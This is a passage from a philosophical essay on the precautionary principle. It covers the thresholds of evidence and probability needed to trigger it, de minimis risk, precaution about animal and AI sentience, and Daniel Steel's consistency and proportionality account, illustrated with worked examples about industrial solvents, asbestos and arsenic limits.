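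Under fixed thresholds, evidence slightly weaker than E leads to no action even if the threat is enormous, while slightly stronger evidence of a much smaller threat leads to the full remedy. A regulator could avoid this by adopting several sets of thresholds, such as requiring monitoring on slight evidence of a catastrophe and strict limits on good evidence of a lesser harm. Randall's wording also sets a minimum for the remedy but no maximum, so a total ban would always be potent enough. His separate requirement that a precaution should not raise the overall level of threat rules out some excessive remedies, but not those that are merely expensive.

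### Filling in the parts precisely

Turner and Hartzell accept Manson's structure but doubt that anyone can fill it in both clearly and plausibly. One of Manson's requirements for an adequate version is that it define its concepts clearly. Turner and Hartzell test whether this can be done by amending the Wingspread statement several times, and each amendment raises a new difficulty.

The statement does not specify who must take the measures or pay for them. Turner and Hartzell therefore assign the duty to whoever is "doing or contributing to" the activity. But it is unclear whether shoppers contribute to genetic engineering when they buy unlabelled food, or whether a government contributes when it fails to regulate. The statement also covers human health and the environment, which can conflict. A genetically modified crop might relieve hunger but damage the surrounding ecosystem. Writing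 a separate principle for each does not resolve the conflict unless one takes priority.

It is also hard to say what counts as a threat of harm. Large-scale spraying of pesticides can clearly harm the environment, but it is less clear whether a little weed killer in a kitchen garden poses such a threat. People may also be wrong about what is harmful. For many years they believed that forest fires always damaged the environment, but ecologists now think otherwise.

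The remedy raises the most serious difficulties. A "precautionary measure" might mean giving up the activity, making the harm less likely, reducing the harm, or repairing it afterwards. For the solvent, these could be a ban, enclosed machines, early screening for cancer, and a compensation fund. Turner and Hartzell try requiring whatever measure the responsible party judges most effective. But a weak knowledge condition makes the remedy harder to choose, because the less anyone understands about how an activity causes harm, the harder it is to tell which measure would prevent it. The most effective measure may also be excessive, so they try "most cost-effective" instead, but object that identifying such a measure seems to require a cost-benefit analysis, which the principle was supposed to avoid.

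These last two objections are weaker than they look. An official often knows how people come into contact with a substance long before she knows what it does to them. If workers inhale the solvent, an enclosed machine reduces their exposure, whatever the dangerous dose turns out to be. She can find the cheapest way to halve their exposure using only engineering and prices. She needs to know how many cancers this would prevent only to decide whether halving exposure is worth the money, or whether to go further. Turner and Hartzell are right that the word "cost-effective" does not settle those questions.

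They suspect that the precautionary principle is plausible only because it is vague. Their evidence is a series of amendments to a single text, so it cannot show that no precise version would work. They grant that vagueness may be useful if the principle is a slogan, like "sustainability", that people unite around to show their concern for the environment. But they argue that a vague moral principle or decision rule does not give specific verdicts.

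The philosopher David Resnik has defended a version that is vague in every part. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it requires "reasonable measures to prevent or mitigate threats that are plausible and serious", and Resnik insists that what is reasonable depends on the situation. The principle can still be applied in clear cases. For example, a factory inspector in 1912 could have used it to require ventilation, because nobody doubts that cancer is serious and few people would call an inexpensive fan unreasonable. It is much less useful for choosing between arsenic limits of 10 and 50 parts per billion, because people disagree about what is reasonable there.

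More precise wording would make the verdicts more definite, but it would not show that they were right. An official whose principle combines "suspected" with "ban" knows what to do about the solvent. But if the manufacturer asks why she did not write "limit exposure" instead, she cannot find an answer in Manson's schema. Steel later proposed a rule for fitting the remedy to the damage and the knowledge.

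## How plausible a threat must be

Writers have set the knowledge condition somewhere between bare possibility and proof by requiring a minimum probability or a minimum grade of evidence. Resnik uses a test of plausibility that is neither of these. The choice matters because the same threat can meet one standard and fail another.

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, compare two coins. We have the strongest possible evidence that one is fair. The other has either two heads or two tails, and we don't know which. The probability of heads on the next toss is one half for both, but we should be much more confident in that figure for the fair coin. Similarly, scientists may have studied one chemical for decades and barely looked at another, yet estimate the same probability of harm for both. A rule that requires only a minimum probability of harm would treat the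 two chemicals alike, but one that requires a minimum grade of evidence would distinguish them.

### Minimum probabilities

The most familiar threshold takes its name from a legal maxim, *de minimis non curat lex*, which means that the law does not concern itself with trifles. In the 1980s the US Food and Drug Administration applied the idea to risk. Many substances can in principle cause cancer, but the agency thought it right to ignore those that were extremely unlikely to do so in the amounts people actually use. Carter and Peterson give as one example a 1-in-19-billion lifetime risk of cancer from certain food additives.

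A de minimis threshold is a level of probability or evidence below which decision-makers ignore a possible harm. The usual argument for a threshold is that without one, the precautionary principle would apply to even the most trivial activity, since anything we do might turn out terribly. Christian Munthe makes this argument in a 2011 book on precaution.

It is much harder to say where the threshold should be. In 2002 Martin Peterson rejected three proposals. One was to ignore any man-made risk no greater than the natural risk of the same kind, but some natural risks, such as radon, are worth worrying about. Another was to ignore risks whose effects nobody could ever detect. Peterson answered this with an example from Sven Ove Hansson, in which three substances each raise the chance of death by half a percentage point. Among 1,000 exposed people, each substance kills five. If almost nobody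 would have died otherwise, doctors can identify the victims. If ten would have died anyway, statisticians can find the five extra deaths but cannot say whose they were. If a hundred would have died anyway, nobody can distinguish the extra five from random variation. The substance is equally deadly in each case, so whether its effects can be detected is a poor guide to how much the risk matters.

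The remaining proposal was a specific probability, such as one in a million. Peterson asked why anyone should ignore a risk of exactly that size but not one slightly larger. He settled for a vague limit, with clear cases on either side and no sharp line between them.

Others apply the threshold to expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. This version would not ignore a possible enormous disaster merely because it was improbable. Lundgren and Stefánsson object to both versions.

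### Grades of evidence and Resnik's plausibility

A minimum grade of evidence specifies what kind of support a warning needs but not how large the risk must be. For a solvent, the minimum might be one sound animal experiment or an unusual number of cancers among the workers who use it. An official can check whether such evidence exists even when nobody can calculate a probability. But new threats have had little study, and a demanding grade rewards companies that avoid looking for harm. Nobody had surveyed the health of asbestos workers in 1906, so a rule that required evidence from a survey would have protected the manufacturers until someone carried one out.

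Resnik's principle of taking reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats is meant for cases where the evidence does not yield usable probabilities. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he calls a threat plausible if there are scientific arguments for the hypothesis behind it. These can appeal to the hypothesis's coherence, explanatory power, precision or simplicity, or to analogies and precedents. By these criteria, the danger of asbestos was plausible in 1906. Inhaled dust would have explained why nine people from one workroom had died, and the French inspector's report of some 50 deaths was a precedent. The story in which a ban on a solvent leads to a world war is not plausible, because it has no precedent and explains nothing.

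Resnik insists that a plausible threat need not be even minimally probable. For example, a giant asteroid impact this year is plausible because scientists understand how it would happen and know that such impacts have happened before, but the chance is minute. Requiring plausibility therefore excludes fanciful threats but, unlike requiring a minimum probability, keeps well-understood ones that are extremely unlikely.

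This depends heavily on what counts as "reasonable". Resnik's criteria for a reasonable measure include effectiveness, cost-effectiveness, proportionality to the threat and a realistic attitude towards it. A telescope survey might be a reasonable response to the asteroid, but moving everyone underground would not be. To apply these criteria, though, an official has to consider how likely the impact is, so probability still affects her choice of remedy.

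*Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments with dangerous pathogens, reports a related challenge from the philosopher Steve Clarke. Frida Kuhlau and colleagues had proposed requiring scientists to take precautions wherever there is "serious and credible concern" that their work could threaten health or security. Clarke asked why cost-benefit analysis should need any such supplement. The same question might apply to Resnik, since a cost-benefit analyst can accept that a plausible danger exists. Resnik's best answer is probably that the analyst may be unable to quantify the danger, and that analysts too easily leave out what they cannot quantify. His principle at least requires them to consider it.

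### When the remedy passes the test too

Defenders of precaution, including Peterson and Sandin, have proposed a minimum threshold in response to the charge of incoherence. Steel replies that the conflict returns whenever the remedy's harmful effects also reach the threshold. Suppose the threshold is a probability of 1 in 1,000. A pesticide has a 1-in-100 chance of causing serious harm, and banning it has a 1-in-200 chance of causing a serious food shortage. Both dangers exceed the threshold, so the principle both requires and forbids the ban.

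Raising the minimum to 1 in 150 would remove this conflict. But officials would then have to ignore another pesticide with a 1-in-160 chance of serious harm, even if banning it would endanger no one. A higher minimum produces fewer conflicts only because the principle applies to fewer threats.

Steel's argument works just as well against the other standards. The danger of starvation in Zambia, for example, was plausible by any of Resnik's criteria, and there was good evidence for it.

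### A hundred small risks

A threshold can also let through too much. Suppose that a regulator ignores any activity with less than a 0.001 chance of causing a disaster. A hundred companies apply to her for permits. Each of their activities has a 0.0009 chance of causing a disaster, independently of the others, so she approves them all. The chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − 0.0009)^100 ≈ 0.086,

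or about 8.6%, which is 86 times her threshold. If one company had proposed all hundred activities as a single project, she would have had to investigate it.

Lundgren and Stefánsson use this kind of case to pose a dilemma. They first argue that no single threshold can suit every context. A lifetime risk of one in a trillion may seem negligible to us, but in a world of 10^20 people it would mean about a hundred million deaths. The threshold must therefore depend on how many people bear the risk, and someone has to decide which people to count.

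If each community decides for itself which risks are negligible, the results can be terrible. Imagine a chemical that gives each of ten million people a one-in-a-million chance of dying. A town of 10,000 has only about a 1% chance of losing anyone, and its council might reasonably call that negligible. A thousand such councils could all agree, even though someone in the country will almost certainly die and the expected number of deaths is ten. Lundgren and Stefánsson think that a sure death can never be de minimis.

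The alternative is to assess the risk for the whole population over time. A regulator would then have to consider people not yet born and other chemicals that companies may introduce later. No real regulator can do this. Even if one could, the rule would no longer save her any work, which was one of the main reasons for having it.

They have a separate objection to ignoring small risks completely. Suppose a committee is choosing between two playground paints that are alike except that one can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the chance that such a child will visit the playground is below the threshold, the committee must rank the paints as equally good. But the safer paint is never worse and might be better, so the committee should obviously choose it. In decision theory, a rule that denies this violates dominance. The committee could use small risks to break ties,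 but it would still have to choose the more dangerous paint if that paint were a cent cheaper.

(Stefánsson has also proved a theorem against precautionary thresholds.)

### Can de minimis be saved?

Aven and Seif (2022), in *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle in a risk analysis context*, defend the principle as meaningful and useful for handling risk in practice. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) replied in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, which examines a proposal to add a threshold for the knowledge behind an estimate. Requiring good knowledge would prevent some mistakes, such as dismissing a chemical that nobody has tested, but small risks would still add up. Even if we knew for certain that each of the hundred activities had a 0.0009 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would still be 8.6%.

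In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2022), the philosopher Martin Smith keeps expected utility for the risks that count, but defines negligible risks by how abnormal the bad outcome would be rather than how improbable it is. For example, a given ticket is very unlikely to win a large lottery, but its winning would not be abnormal, since some ticket has to win. It would be abnormal for a bridge to collapse under a single cyclist, because something must have gone wrong with the bridge.

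This fits the way people ignore small risks in everyday life. Whether it solves the problem of accumulation is less clear, since in a country with enough bridges, one will eventually collapse. In *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) gave three arguments against Smith's theory and extended their earlier case to cover it. Smith replied to all three in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* and suggested modifications to the theory. One of his possible answers to the objection about dominance is to accept the result, which is consistent but hard to explain to the people affected.

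A more modest defence is that officials have limited time. Very small risks may also be unusually expensive to remove, in which case a threshold often leads to the same decision as a full analysis. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that one cannot know this without considering the total risk. That seems too demanding. The regulator with the hundred permits could set a limit of 0.001 for the whole group and allow each activity 0.00001. She would have to guess how many applications to expect and could not foresee everything, but she would avoid the worst of the problem. De minimis is defensible as a rule about where to spend effort, provided someone occasionally adds up the risks it has let through. This defence does not show that a small risk is no reason to choose the safer paint.

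### Should the threshold depend on the stakes?

Carter and Peterson compare two cases in which there is evidence that an experimental nuclear reactor will melt down. The accident would kill ten people in one case and ten billion in the other. A principle with a fixed standard of evidence requires equally good evidence in both cases. That is hard to believe, since weaker evidence should surely be enough when ten billion lives are at stake.

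The formula for comparing a ban with the activity gives a reason for this. If the ban carries no danger of catastrophe, it is worth imposing when *p* × *L* is greater than *b*. Multiplying the loss *L* by a billion therefore divides the probability *p* needed to justify the ban by a billion. Defenders of precaution may not welcome this explanation, because it relies on the weighing of costs and benefits they hoped to avoid.

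Carter and Peterson raise a different difficulty, which is that if the standard depends on how severe the damage is, someone has to judge the severity, and people disagree about it. An environmental agency would consider the extinction of a salmon species in Alaska grave, but a construction company might not. In 2012 the discovery of a spider that people had believed extinct delayed a $15 million highway project in Texas for several weeks, and environmentalists and builders disagreed profoundly about how much the spider mattered.

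They consider and reject three ways to settle whose view counts. If it is enough that anyone considers the damage severe, the standard of plausibility will be low for almost everything. If everyone's view counts equally, the average will hardly depend on the actual damage, because developers always understate it and environmental agencies always overstate it. If different views count in different contexts, we need another rule for choosing among them.

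Steglich-Petersen, in *The epistemology of the precautionary principle*, replies that this problem is familiar, because any rule that uses costs and values requires someone to decide between competing interests. Political institutions exist partly to do this. Once they have judged how bad the extinction would be, they can use that judgment to set the standard of evidence. Carter and Peterson answer that the difficulty they raise is with formulating the principle, not just with applying it.

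Steglich-Petersen has the stronger argument here. The claim that an average of people's views would not vary with the amount of damage is empirical, and it is implausible when the differences in damage are large. A developer may not care about a spider, but he will rate ten billion deaths as worse than ten. The puzzle does show that scientists cannot set the threshold alone, because it depends partly on a judgment about what matters.

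### Doubts about the estimate

Carter and Peterson's other puzzle concerns the reliability of a probability. Suppose an expert puts the chance that a substance causes cancer at one in a billion, but her estimate has only a 1% chance of being correct. It would be ridiculous to call the risk negligible. But multiplying the two figures gives 0.01 × 10^−9 = 10^−11, which makes the substance appear safer the less we trust the estimate.

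We could instead set separate thresholds for risk and confidence, and require a substance to meet both. For example, its risk might count as negligible if it is below one in a million and we are at least 95% sure of this estimate. A risk of 0.9 in a million with 95.1% confidence would then be negligible, but a risk of one in a trillion with 94.9% confidence would not, even though the second substance looks far safer.

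Carter and Peterson also consider calculating the probability that the substance is safe, which gives 0.01 × (1 − 10^−9), or just under 1%. On this calculation, less confidence gives a lower probability of safety, as it should. But they call it ad hoc, because they see no reason to prefer it to the calculation that gave the wrong answer. Steglich-Petersen argues that the burden of proof provides a reason. Under the Wingspread statement and many other formulations, whoever proposes an activity must show that it is safe, so the probability of safety is the relevant one. Carter and Peterson reply, correctly, that a burden of proof determines who must supply the information and not how to combine it.

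But both calculations leave something out. Multiplying the risks assumes that if the estimate is wrong, the substance is harmless. Multiplying the chances of safety assumes that if the estimate is wrong, the substance is certain to cause cancer. Probability theory requires neither assumption. If *r* is the chance of cancer when the estimate is wrong, the overall chance is

0.01 × 10^−9 + 0.99 × *r*.

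If *r* is 1 in 1,000, this comes to about 1 in 1,000, nearly a million times the expert's figure. Low confidence usually makes a tiny estimate more worrying because it could be too low by much more than it could be too high. But in an example from Steglich-Petersen, a man reads that the chance of thunderstorms is 80% and then suspects he has read the forecast for another city. His doubt alone gives him no reason to raise or lower the figure.

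This solves the arithmetical part of the puzzle, but someone still has to supply *r*, and often nobody can. *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle* instead proposes applying precaution to "realistic possibilities" of harm. This standard seems closer to Resnik's plausibility than to a minimum probability, and it is a sensible fallback when any value of *r* would be invented.

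### Animals and machines that may be sentient

Suppose a legislature is considering whether to ban boiling crabs alive. It wants to prevent pain, but it isn't certain that crabs feel any. A minimum probability is of little use here, because nobody knows how to calculate the chance that a crab is sentient, meaning that it has experiences that feel good or bad. The legislature could instead require one sound experiment in which crabs gave up something they wanted to avoid an injury. It would then have to decide whether a result for one species covers all crabs, and whether it covers lobsters.

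The philosopher Jonathan Birch has extended the precautionary principle to animals and to other uncertain cases, including human foetuses and some AI systems. His 2024 threshold, which contains no number, is a chance of sentience that it would be "irresponsible to ignore", as McClelland (2026) reports in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*. The threshold is therefore partly a moral judgment. Conscientious people can disagree about what is irresponsible, so the threshold needs a procedure for deciding who is right.

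In a comment on Birch's extension of the principle to animals, Colin Klein finds it plausible but doubts that a law can make the protection proportional. Following Steel, he treats precaution as a norm about how to make rules, and expects the resulting laws to be coarser than we would like. For instance, a statute that covers all crabs cannot easily give more protection to the species with better evidence. Klein suggests addressing this problem with a parallel from the ethics of studying looted artifacts.

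McClelland objects that any estimate of the chance that an AI system is sentient has a large margin of error, because researchers disagree about what the signs of consciousness are and whether they apply to machines. If the estimates for one system range from almost zero to 50%, we can't tell whether it meets a threshold of 10%. He doubts that better measurements will help, since he thinks consciousness resists scientific explanation.

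Using uncertainty itself as the trigger doesn't avoid this problem. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that nobody should create an AI whose consciousness is uncertain. McClelland replies that people also disagree about which cases are uncertain. Some confidently rule out consciousness in current language models, and others do not.

His own proposal is to ask the easier question of whether the system has states that would be pleasant or unpleasant if it were conscious. He compares this to asking whether sharks see colour. Sharks lack the cone cells needed to tell colours apart, so we can rule out colour experiences without deciding whether sharks are conscious. Similarly, a machine with no states that would be pleasant or unpleasant cannot suffer, whether or not it is conscious. This could rule out some systems, but the original uncertainty remains for the rest.

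McClelland's objection is serious for any threshold that assumes a fairly precise estimate, but it is less damaging if the principle includes a rule for cases that nobody can place above or below the threshold. A legislature might count a case as above the threshold whenever the margin of error crosses it, which means preferring false alarms to missed harms. That is acceptable if the remedy is relatively low-cost, and McClelland himself describes the principle as requiring only such measures. It would be much harder to accept if the remedy were a ban.

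### Writing a threshold

An agency responsible for metal-cleaning solvents might adopt this rule:

> The agency must consider precautions when a sound animal experiment, or an unexplained excess of illness among workers, links a solvent to a serious disease. It must assess together all the solvents that factories use for the same purpose. An independent panel decides whether the evidence is good enough, and if the panel cannot agree, the agency must treat it as good enough.

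The rule specifies a grade of evidence that the agency can recognise without calculating a probability. The animal experiments on trichloroethylene would meet it. If a similar rule had covered dusts, asbestos would probably have come under it in 1906 because of the French inspector's report. For a danger that could kill millions, the agency should accept weaker evidence. Elected officials should decide how much weaker, since that depends on how they value what is at stake.

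The assessment covers the whole group of solvents in all the factories that use them, so a manufacturer can't escape the rule by pointing out that the danger from his own product in his own factory is negligible. The panel has to be independent because a company is a poor judge of the evidence against its own product, as Turner Brothers showed when its directors tried to stop Doll from publishing.

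Another advantage of assessing the solvents together is that if the agency is considering a ban on trichloroethylene, it must also examine the solvents that would replace it and hold the evidence against them to the same standard.

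## Steel's meta-principle, consistency and efficiency

Officials can use a threshold to decide when to consider a precaution, but not which precaution to take. Daniel Steel connects the two questions in work published from 2013 onwards, most fully in his 2015 book. Munthe (2015), in *Precaution, Bioethics and Normative Justification*, calls the book the best general philosophical treatment of precaution to date, but criticises it at length.

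Steel's account combines a rule about decision methods, which Steel calls the meta-precautionary principle, with an adjustable rule for particular threats. Like Manson's schema, the adjustable rule has slots for damage, knowledge and remedy. A proportionality requirement limits how officials may fill them.

### A rule about rules

Under the meta-precautionary principle, governments should not treat uncertainty as grounds for doing nothing about a serious environmental threat. This is almost exactly the weak version, but Steel reads it as a restriction on how officials decide. A regulator setting a limit on arsenic in drinking water, for example, should not use a method that scientific uncertainty can paralyse, but the principle doesn't determine whether the limit should be 50, 10 or 5 parts per billion.

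Steel's main target is cost-benefit analysis that multiplies each outcome by its probability and so cannot be finished without the probabilities. If the law also says that officials may regulate only after showing that the benefits exceed the costs, they cannot regulate until the analysis is finished. In February 1981 Ronald Reagan ordered American agencies to put every new federal regulation through a cost-benefit analysis before approving it. Under a strict order of that kind, a British factory inspector could not have required ventilation against asbestos in 1912.

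The meta-principle therefore asks governments to give up a method that some of them use, and Munthe agrees that this is enough to make it more than trivial. But it only excludes methods, and the ones it leaves can disagree. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Sven Ove Hansson about a lake that is dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Adding iron acetate might save it, but would do some harm to animals that drink the water. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5, the possible results are:

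| | Only iron acetate saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin favours doing nothing, because −12 is better than −17. Another rule, minimax regret, favours the option with the smallest maximum shortfall from the best choice in hindsight. That option is adding iron acetate, which falls short by at most 5, while doing nothing could fall short by 7. Neither rule needs probabilities, so the meta-principle allows both. Steel argues that the precautionary principle cannot be identical to two rules that contradict each other, and he relies on the rest of his account to narrow the choice.

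### Why plain proportionality was not enough

For Steel, a "version" of the precautionary principle states that a particular damage condition and a particular knowledge condition are enough to justify a particular remedy. One of his examples bans any activity that might lead to irreversible harm. Another calls for a substitute, if one is feasible, when there is some scientific evidence of such harm. Officials can use different versions for different problems. Steel leaves out the fourth element that Sandin added, which specifies whether a remedy is mandatory or merely permitted. He thinks what the principle recommends is a separate question from whether to follow it in a given situation.

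Defenders of precaution had already appealed to proportionality to answer the charge of incoherence. Arie Trouwborst, who surveyed the principle in international law, wrote that precautionary responses "ought to correspond to the perceived dimensions of the risks involved". On this view, a small threat might call for a warning label, and only a grave one might call for a ban.

Steel thinks proportionality is the right idea but that this statement of it is too vague. Sunstein's objection applies to mild remedies too, if their side effects are serious enough to trigger the principle again. If the American government had chosen an arsenic limit of 25 parts per billion instead of 10, the measure would have been milder but might still have driven some people to dig wells with worse water. Plain proportionality would require one response suited to the arsenic and another suited to the wells, but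 would provide no way to choose between them when they conflict.

Under Steel's consistency requirement, a version of the precautionary principle cannot justify a remedy if the same version recommends against it. To apply the test, an official treats her proposed remedy as a new activity and checks whether its effects meet the damage and knowledge conditions she applied to the original threat. If they do, she has to change the version or the remedy.

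*Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (Boyer, 2019) describes one version Steel favours: if there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which an activity can lead to a catastrophe, society should phase the activity out or restrict it significantly. Burning fossil fuels meets this condition, since the resulting climate change could severely harm many millions of people. The remedy might be a carbon tax. Steel cites estimates that an effective carbon tax would reduce world output by between 1% and 3.5% by 2050, and he sees little basis for expecting an economic catastrophe. This version is therefore consistent, because it supports the tax without also forbidding it. Manson's catastrophe principle fails this consistency test because it requires only that a catastrophe be possible.

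Few people would call a loss of 3.5% a catastrophe, but a remedy that cost 15% of world output would be harder to classify. Steel gives clear examples on either side but no general way to compare economic catastrophes with health catastrophes. Anyone applying the test has to make that comparison first.

Proportionality also includes efficiency, the requirement to prefer the less costly of the remedies that can be consistently recommended. Steel adds that officials must not compare costs in a way that turns uncertainty into a reason for continual delay. Efficiency makes sense only among remedies that would do enough about the threat, since otherwise officials would nearly always have to choose a minimal measure, such as a leaflet. Officials therefore need to specify how much a remedy must do to be sufficient.

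### Two solvents

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a procedure from Steel's book. Officials choose a safety target and define harm as a failure to meet it. They then adopt the least demanding knowledge condition that yields a consistent version of the principle. If several precautions are consistent at that level, they choose the cheapest, as efficiency requires.

Suppose the target is no more than one extra cancer per 100,000 workers. Factories clean metal with chemical A, which has caused tumours in an animal experiment. They could switch to chemical B, which nobody has found to be harmful, for $2 million a year, or keep A and enclose their machines for $5 million a year. Enclosed machines would meet the target with either chemical.

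The officials begin with the most lenient rule, "possible harm, so ban". Chemical A might miss the target, so they have to ban it. But factories would then use B, which might also miss the target, so the rule bans B too and counts against a ban on A that works by replacing it with B. "Possible harm, so enclose" also fails, because the seals on the new machines might give off something worse. No remedy passes when the mere possibility of harm is enough to rule it out.

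The officials then raise the required standard of evidence to "some evidence". There is some evidence against A but none against B or the seals. A rule that bans anything there is some evidence against therefore bans only A, and is consistent. A rule that requires enclosure on the same standard is also consistent, but the ban is cheaper, so the officials ban A.

Two years later, researchers find that B also causes tumours in animals. "Some evidence, so ban" now applies to both chemicals, so it can no longer justify a ban on A that leads factories to use B. Enclosing the machines is still consistent. The officials should therefore replace the ban with a requirement to enclose the machines, even though nobody has learned anything new about A.

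Suppose that studies of workers produce strong evidence against A, while B has only the animal results against it. The rule "strong evidence, so ban" would be consistent, and a ban would still be $3 million cheaper than enclosing the machines. If the officials considered only efficiency, they would choose the ban and the factories would return to B. The procedure prevents this because the officials must use the least demanding knowledge condition that works, which is still "some evidence". Under that condition, enclosing the machines is the only consistent option.

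The consistency test can be written as an inequality. If *K* is the knowledge condition, a version can justify a remedy only when

evidence that the remedy misses the target < *K* ≤ evidence that the activity misses the target.

Some value of *K* satisfies this test whenever the evidence against the activity is stronger than the evidence against the remedy. Applying the test therefore means comparing the strength of the two bodies of evidence, which officials can often do without probabilities.

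If the knowledge conditions can be ranked in a single order from lenient to strict, only one can be the least demanding that works. Boyer notes that, in an appendix, Steel proves a uniqueness theorem about suitable versions of the principle. In practice the order may be unclear. For example, toxicologists could disagree about whether a large animal experiment against A is stronger evidence than a small study of workers against B.

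### When no version is consistent

Steel accepts that the precautionary principle justifies no remedy when the evidence that each one would cause harm is at least as strong as the evidence for the threat. His example is pre-emptive war. If no version of the principle can consistently recommend the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, then nobody can defend the invasion by appealing to the principle. Such a version would be hard to find, because everyone knew that a war would kill people, while the threat was in dispute. If damage means serious harm to people, the principle also fails to justify Zambia's refusal of American corn in 2002, because the evidence that people would starve was much stronger than the evidence that the corn would harm them.

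In those cases it seems right that the principle doesn't support the drastic measure. That result is more awkward when the threat may be grave and every remedy is equally suspect. Sune Holm (2019), in *Deciding in the Dark*, considers such a problem in synthetic biology, the design of new organisms. (He is not the Søren Holm who replied to Sandin.) Two critics of precaution, Bedau and Triant, had argued that regulators in this field are deciding in the dark because they know so little about the consequences of their choices. Holm thinks Steel's account is a strong response to the charge of incoherence, but worries that the same problem may arise within it.

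Paralysis could return if regulators knew almost nothing about the effects of releasing an engineered microbe or of banning it. The evidence would be equally weak on both sides, so no value of *K* could satisfy the inequality. The meta-principle seems to forbid this paralysis, since it results only from ignorance. But under the consistency requirement, the principle can't justify any remedy.

The officials could look for another remedy, gather more evidence, or change the target. Suppose there is some evidence that both solvents cause more than one cancer per 100,000 workers, but only A is suspected of causing more than one per 1,000. If they relax the target to one per 1,000, the rule "some evidence, so ban" applies only to A. This is a sensible way to replace a bad chemical with a less bad one, provided the officials admit they are accepting more cancers than they originally thought acceptable.

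Steel and Munthe disagree about what follows from an inconsistency. In his book on precaution, Munthe required that a plausible version of the principle not systematically ban every option. Steel thought this misunderstood consistency, which he claimed already eliminates versions that ban everything. Munthe replies that Steel's test applies to a remedy, not to the version behind it. A version that fails the test every time would be useless in practice but might still be a valid norm, like a rule against needlessly torturing unicorns. Munthe is right about what the definition implies. The difference matters little to an official who follows Steel's procedure, because she will discard a version that never yields a usable remedy, whether or not it is valid.

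### Who chooses the target

It would be more damaging if officials could get almost any answer they wanted by choosing a convenient target. The estimates for the American arsenic rule offer an easy test. Suppose the knowledge condition requires only that some published estimate predicts the harm. The old limit may have caused up to 112 deaths a year, and on the most pessimistic of the income estimates, the cost of the new limit would cause about 29.

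If damage means more than 150 deaths a year, the principle does not apply. If it means more than 50, the old limit meets the condition and the new one doesn't, so officials can consistently adopt the new limit. If it means more than 20, both limits meet the condition, and officials have to demand better evidence or find another remedy. An official who favoured the new limit could therefore help her case by setting the threshold at 50.

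She cannot make a remedy pass the test by changing the number if the evidence that it would exceed any given death toll is always at least as strong as the evidence against the original threat. Choosing a convenient kind of damage would give her more freedom. If Zambia's target had been to keep its own maize free of modified genes, starvation would not have counted as damage, and refusing the corn would have passed easily. A fair target has to cover every serious harm that the activity or the remedy might cause.

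Munthe argues that proportionality gives "scant guidance" about which version of the precautionary principle to use. Officials can set the damage and knowledge conditions in countless ways, and each may produce a proportionate remedy with very different burdens. He thinks Steel needs an ethical theory to choose among them, and objects that Steel avoids one because he does not want the "controversial" commitments that come with it.

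Steel's procedure resolves part of this. Once officials have a target and a list of possible remedies, they are not free to choose whichever knowledge condition they like. But the procedure doesn't determine how many cancers to tolerate, and Boyer also concludes that Steel has not provided a ready-to-use decision rule free of value judgments. That is a weakness only if one expects to get that number from philosophy. An elected legislature can set the target, as long as it does so before anyone compares the remedies and applies the same target to the substitutes. It could still choose badly, but choosing a target merely to suit a favoured policy would be harder.

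Setting the target also requires deciding whether harm to future people counts as much as harm to people now. Steel thinks it should, and argues from what he calls sequential plans, which different generations carry out in stages. Anyone who makes such a plan has to consider whether later generations will be willing to continue it. Munthe replies that they might continue a plan that gave them less weight, perhaps because they want to treat their own descendants better. He adds that the argument seems not to cover people who live after the plan ends. For example, every generation involved might be content to carry out a two-hundred-year plan for storing toxic waste that took no account of a leak in the third century.

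Another drawback of a single target is that all damage beyond it counts the same. Boyer asks how Steel's principle relates to ordinary decision theory, and whether the two might conflict once probabilities become available. They can conflict. Suppose damage means more than ten deaths. An activity has a 1% chance of killing 20 people, and banning it has a 0.5% chance of killing 2,000. If the knowledge condition is a probability of 1%, only the activity meets it, so the ban is consistent. But the expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 with the activity and 0.005 × 2,000 = 10 with the ban, which is fifty times as many.

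Officials could catch this mistake by repeating the test with higher death tolls. If damage means more than 1,000 deaths, only the ban can cause it. But Steel's definition compares a remedy only with the version used to justify it, so it doesn't require officials to repeat the test. If they do repeat it, one version supports the ban while another opposes it, so they need a further reason to choose between them.

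### Is cost-benefit analysis really paralysed?

Steel's complaint is fair against a law that forbids regulation until someone has proved that its benefits exceed its costs, but many analysts do not require that proof. An analyst who knows that the arsenic rule would cost $200 million a year and values a life saved at $6 million can calculate that the rule pays for itself if it saves more than 33 lives a year. The estimates run from 5 to 112, so she cannot say whether it will. But she can tell officials what their decision depends on, and her method does not require them to wait. An analyst in 1912 could have calculated how many deaths a fan had to prevent to justify its price, and an inspector could have judged whether it was likely to prevent that many.

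The analyst could also use her best guess at the missing probability. Steel would not accept that this removes the uncertainty. According to Boyer, Steel defines scientific uncertainty as the lack of a model whose predictions for the task are empirically well confirmed, and a guess is not such a model. But the meta-principle excludes methods that lead to inaction, and an analyst who guesses can still recommend action. Steel therefore needs a different argument against her method, such as that her guess is likely to be badly wrong or that she leaves out harms she cannot quantify.

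Steel also criticises risk trade-off analysis, the study of the dangers that regulations create, because its advocates look for harmful side effects and ignore good ones. This is a fault in the advocates, not the method, since an analyst can count both. His own consistency test has the same gap, because it covers the damage a remedy might cause but not the other, unforeseen damage it might prevent, as strict dust control would have prevented cancer among asbestos workers.

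Steel's system may also count the same danger more than once. He wants precaution to influence how scientists assess evidence as well as how officials act on it. Toxicologists, for instance, usually take a dose that seems acceptable in animals and divide it by 100 to get a safe dose for people. If an agency treats the result as a neutral estimate and then applies a lenient knowledge condition to it, the solvent is subject to two margins of safety where the legislature may have intended one. This is more a problem of reporting than of principle, since toxicologists can give the original dose beside the adjusted one so that the agency knows how much caution the figure already includes.

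### The argument from history

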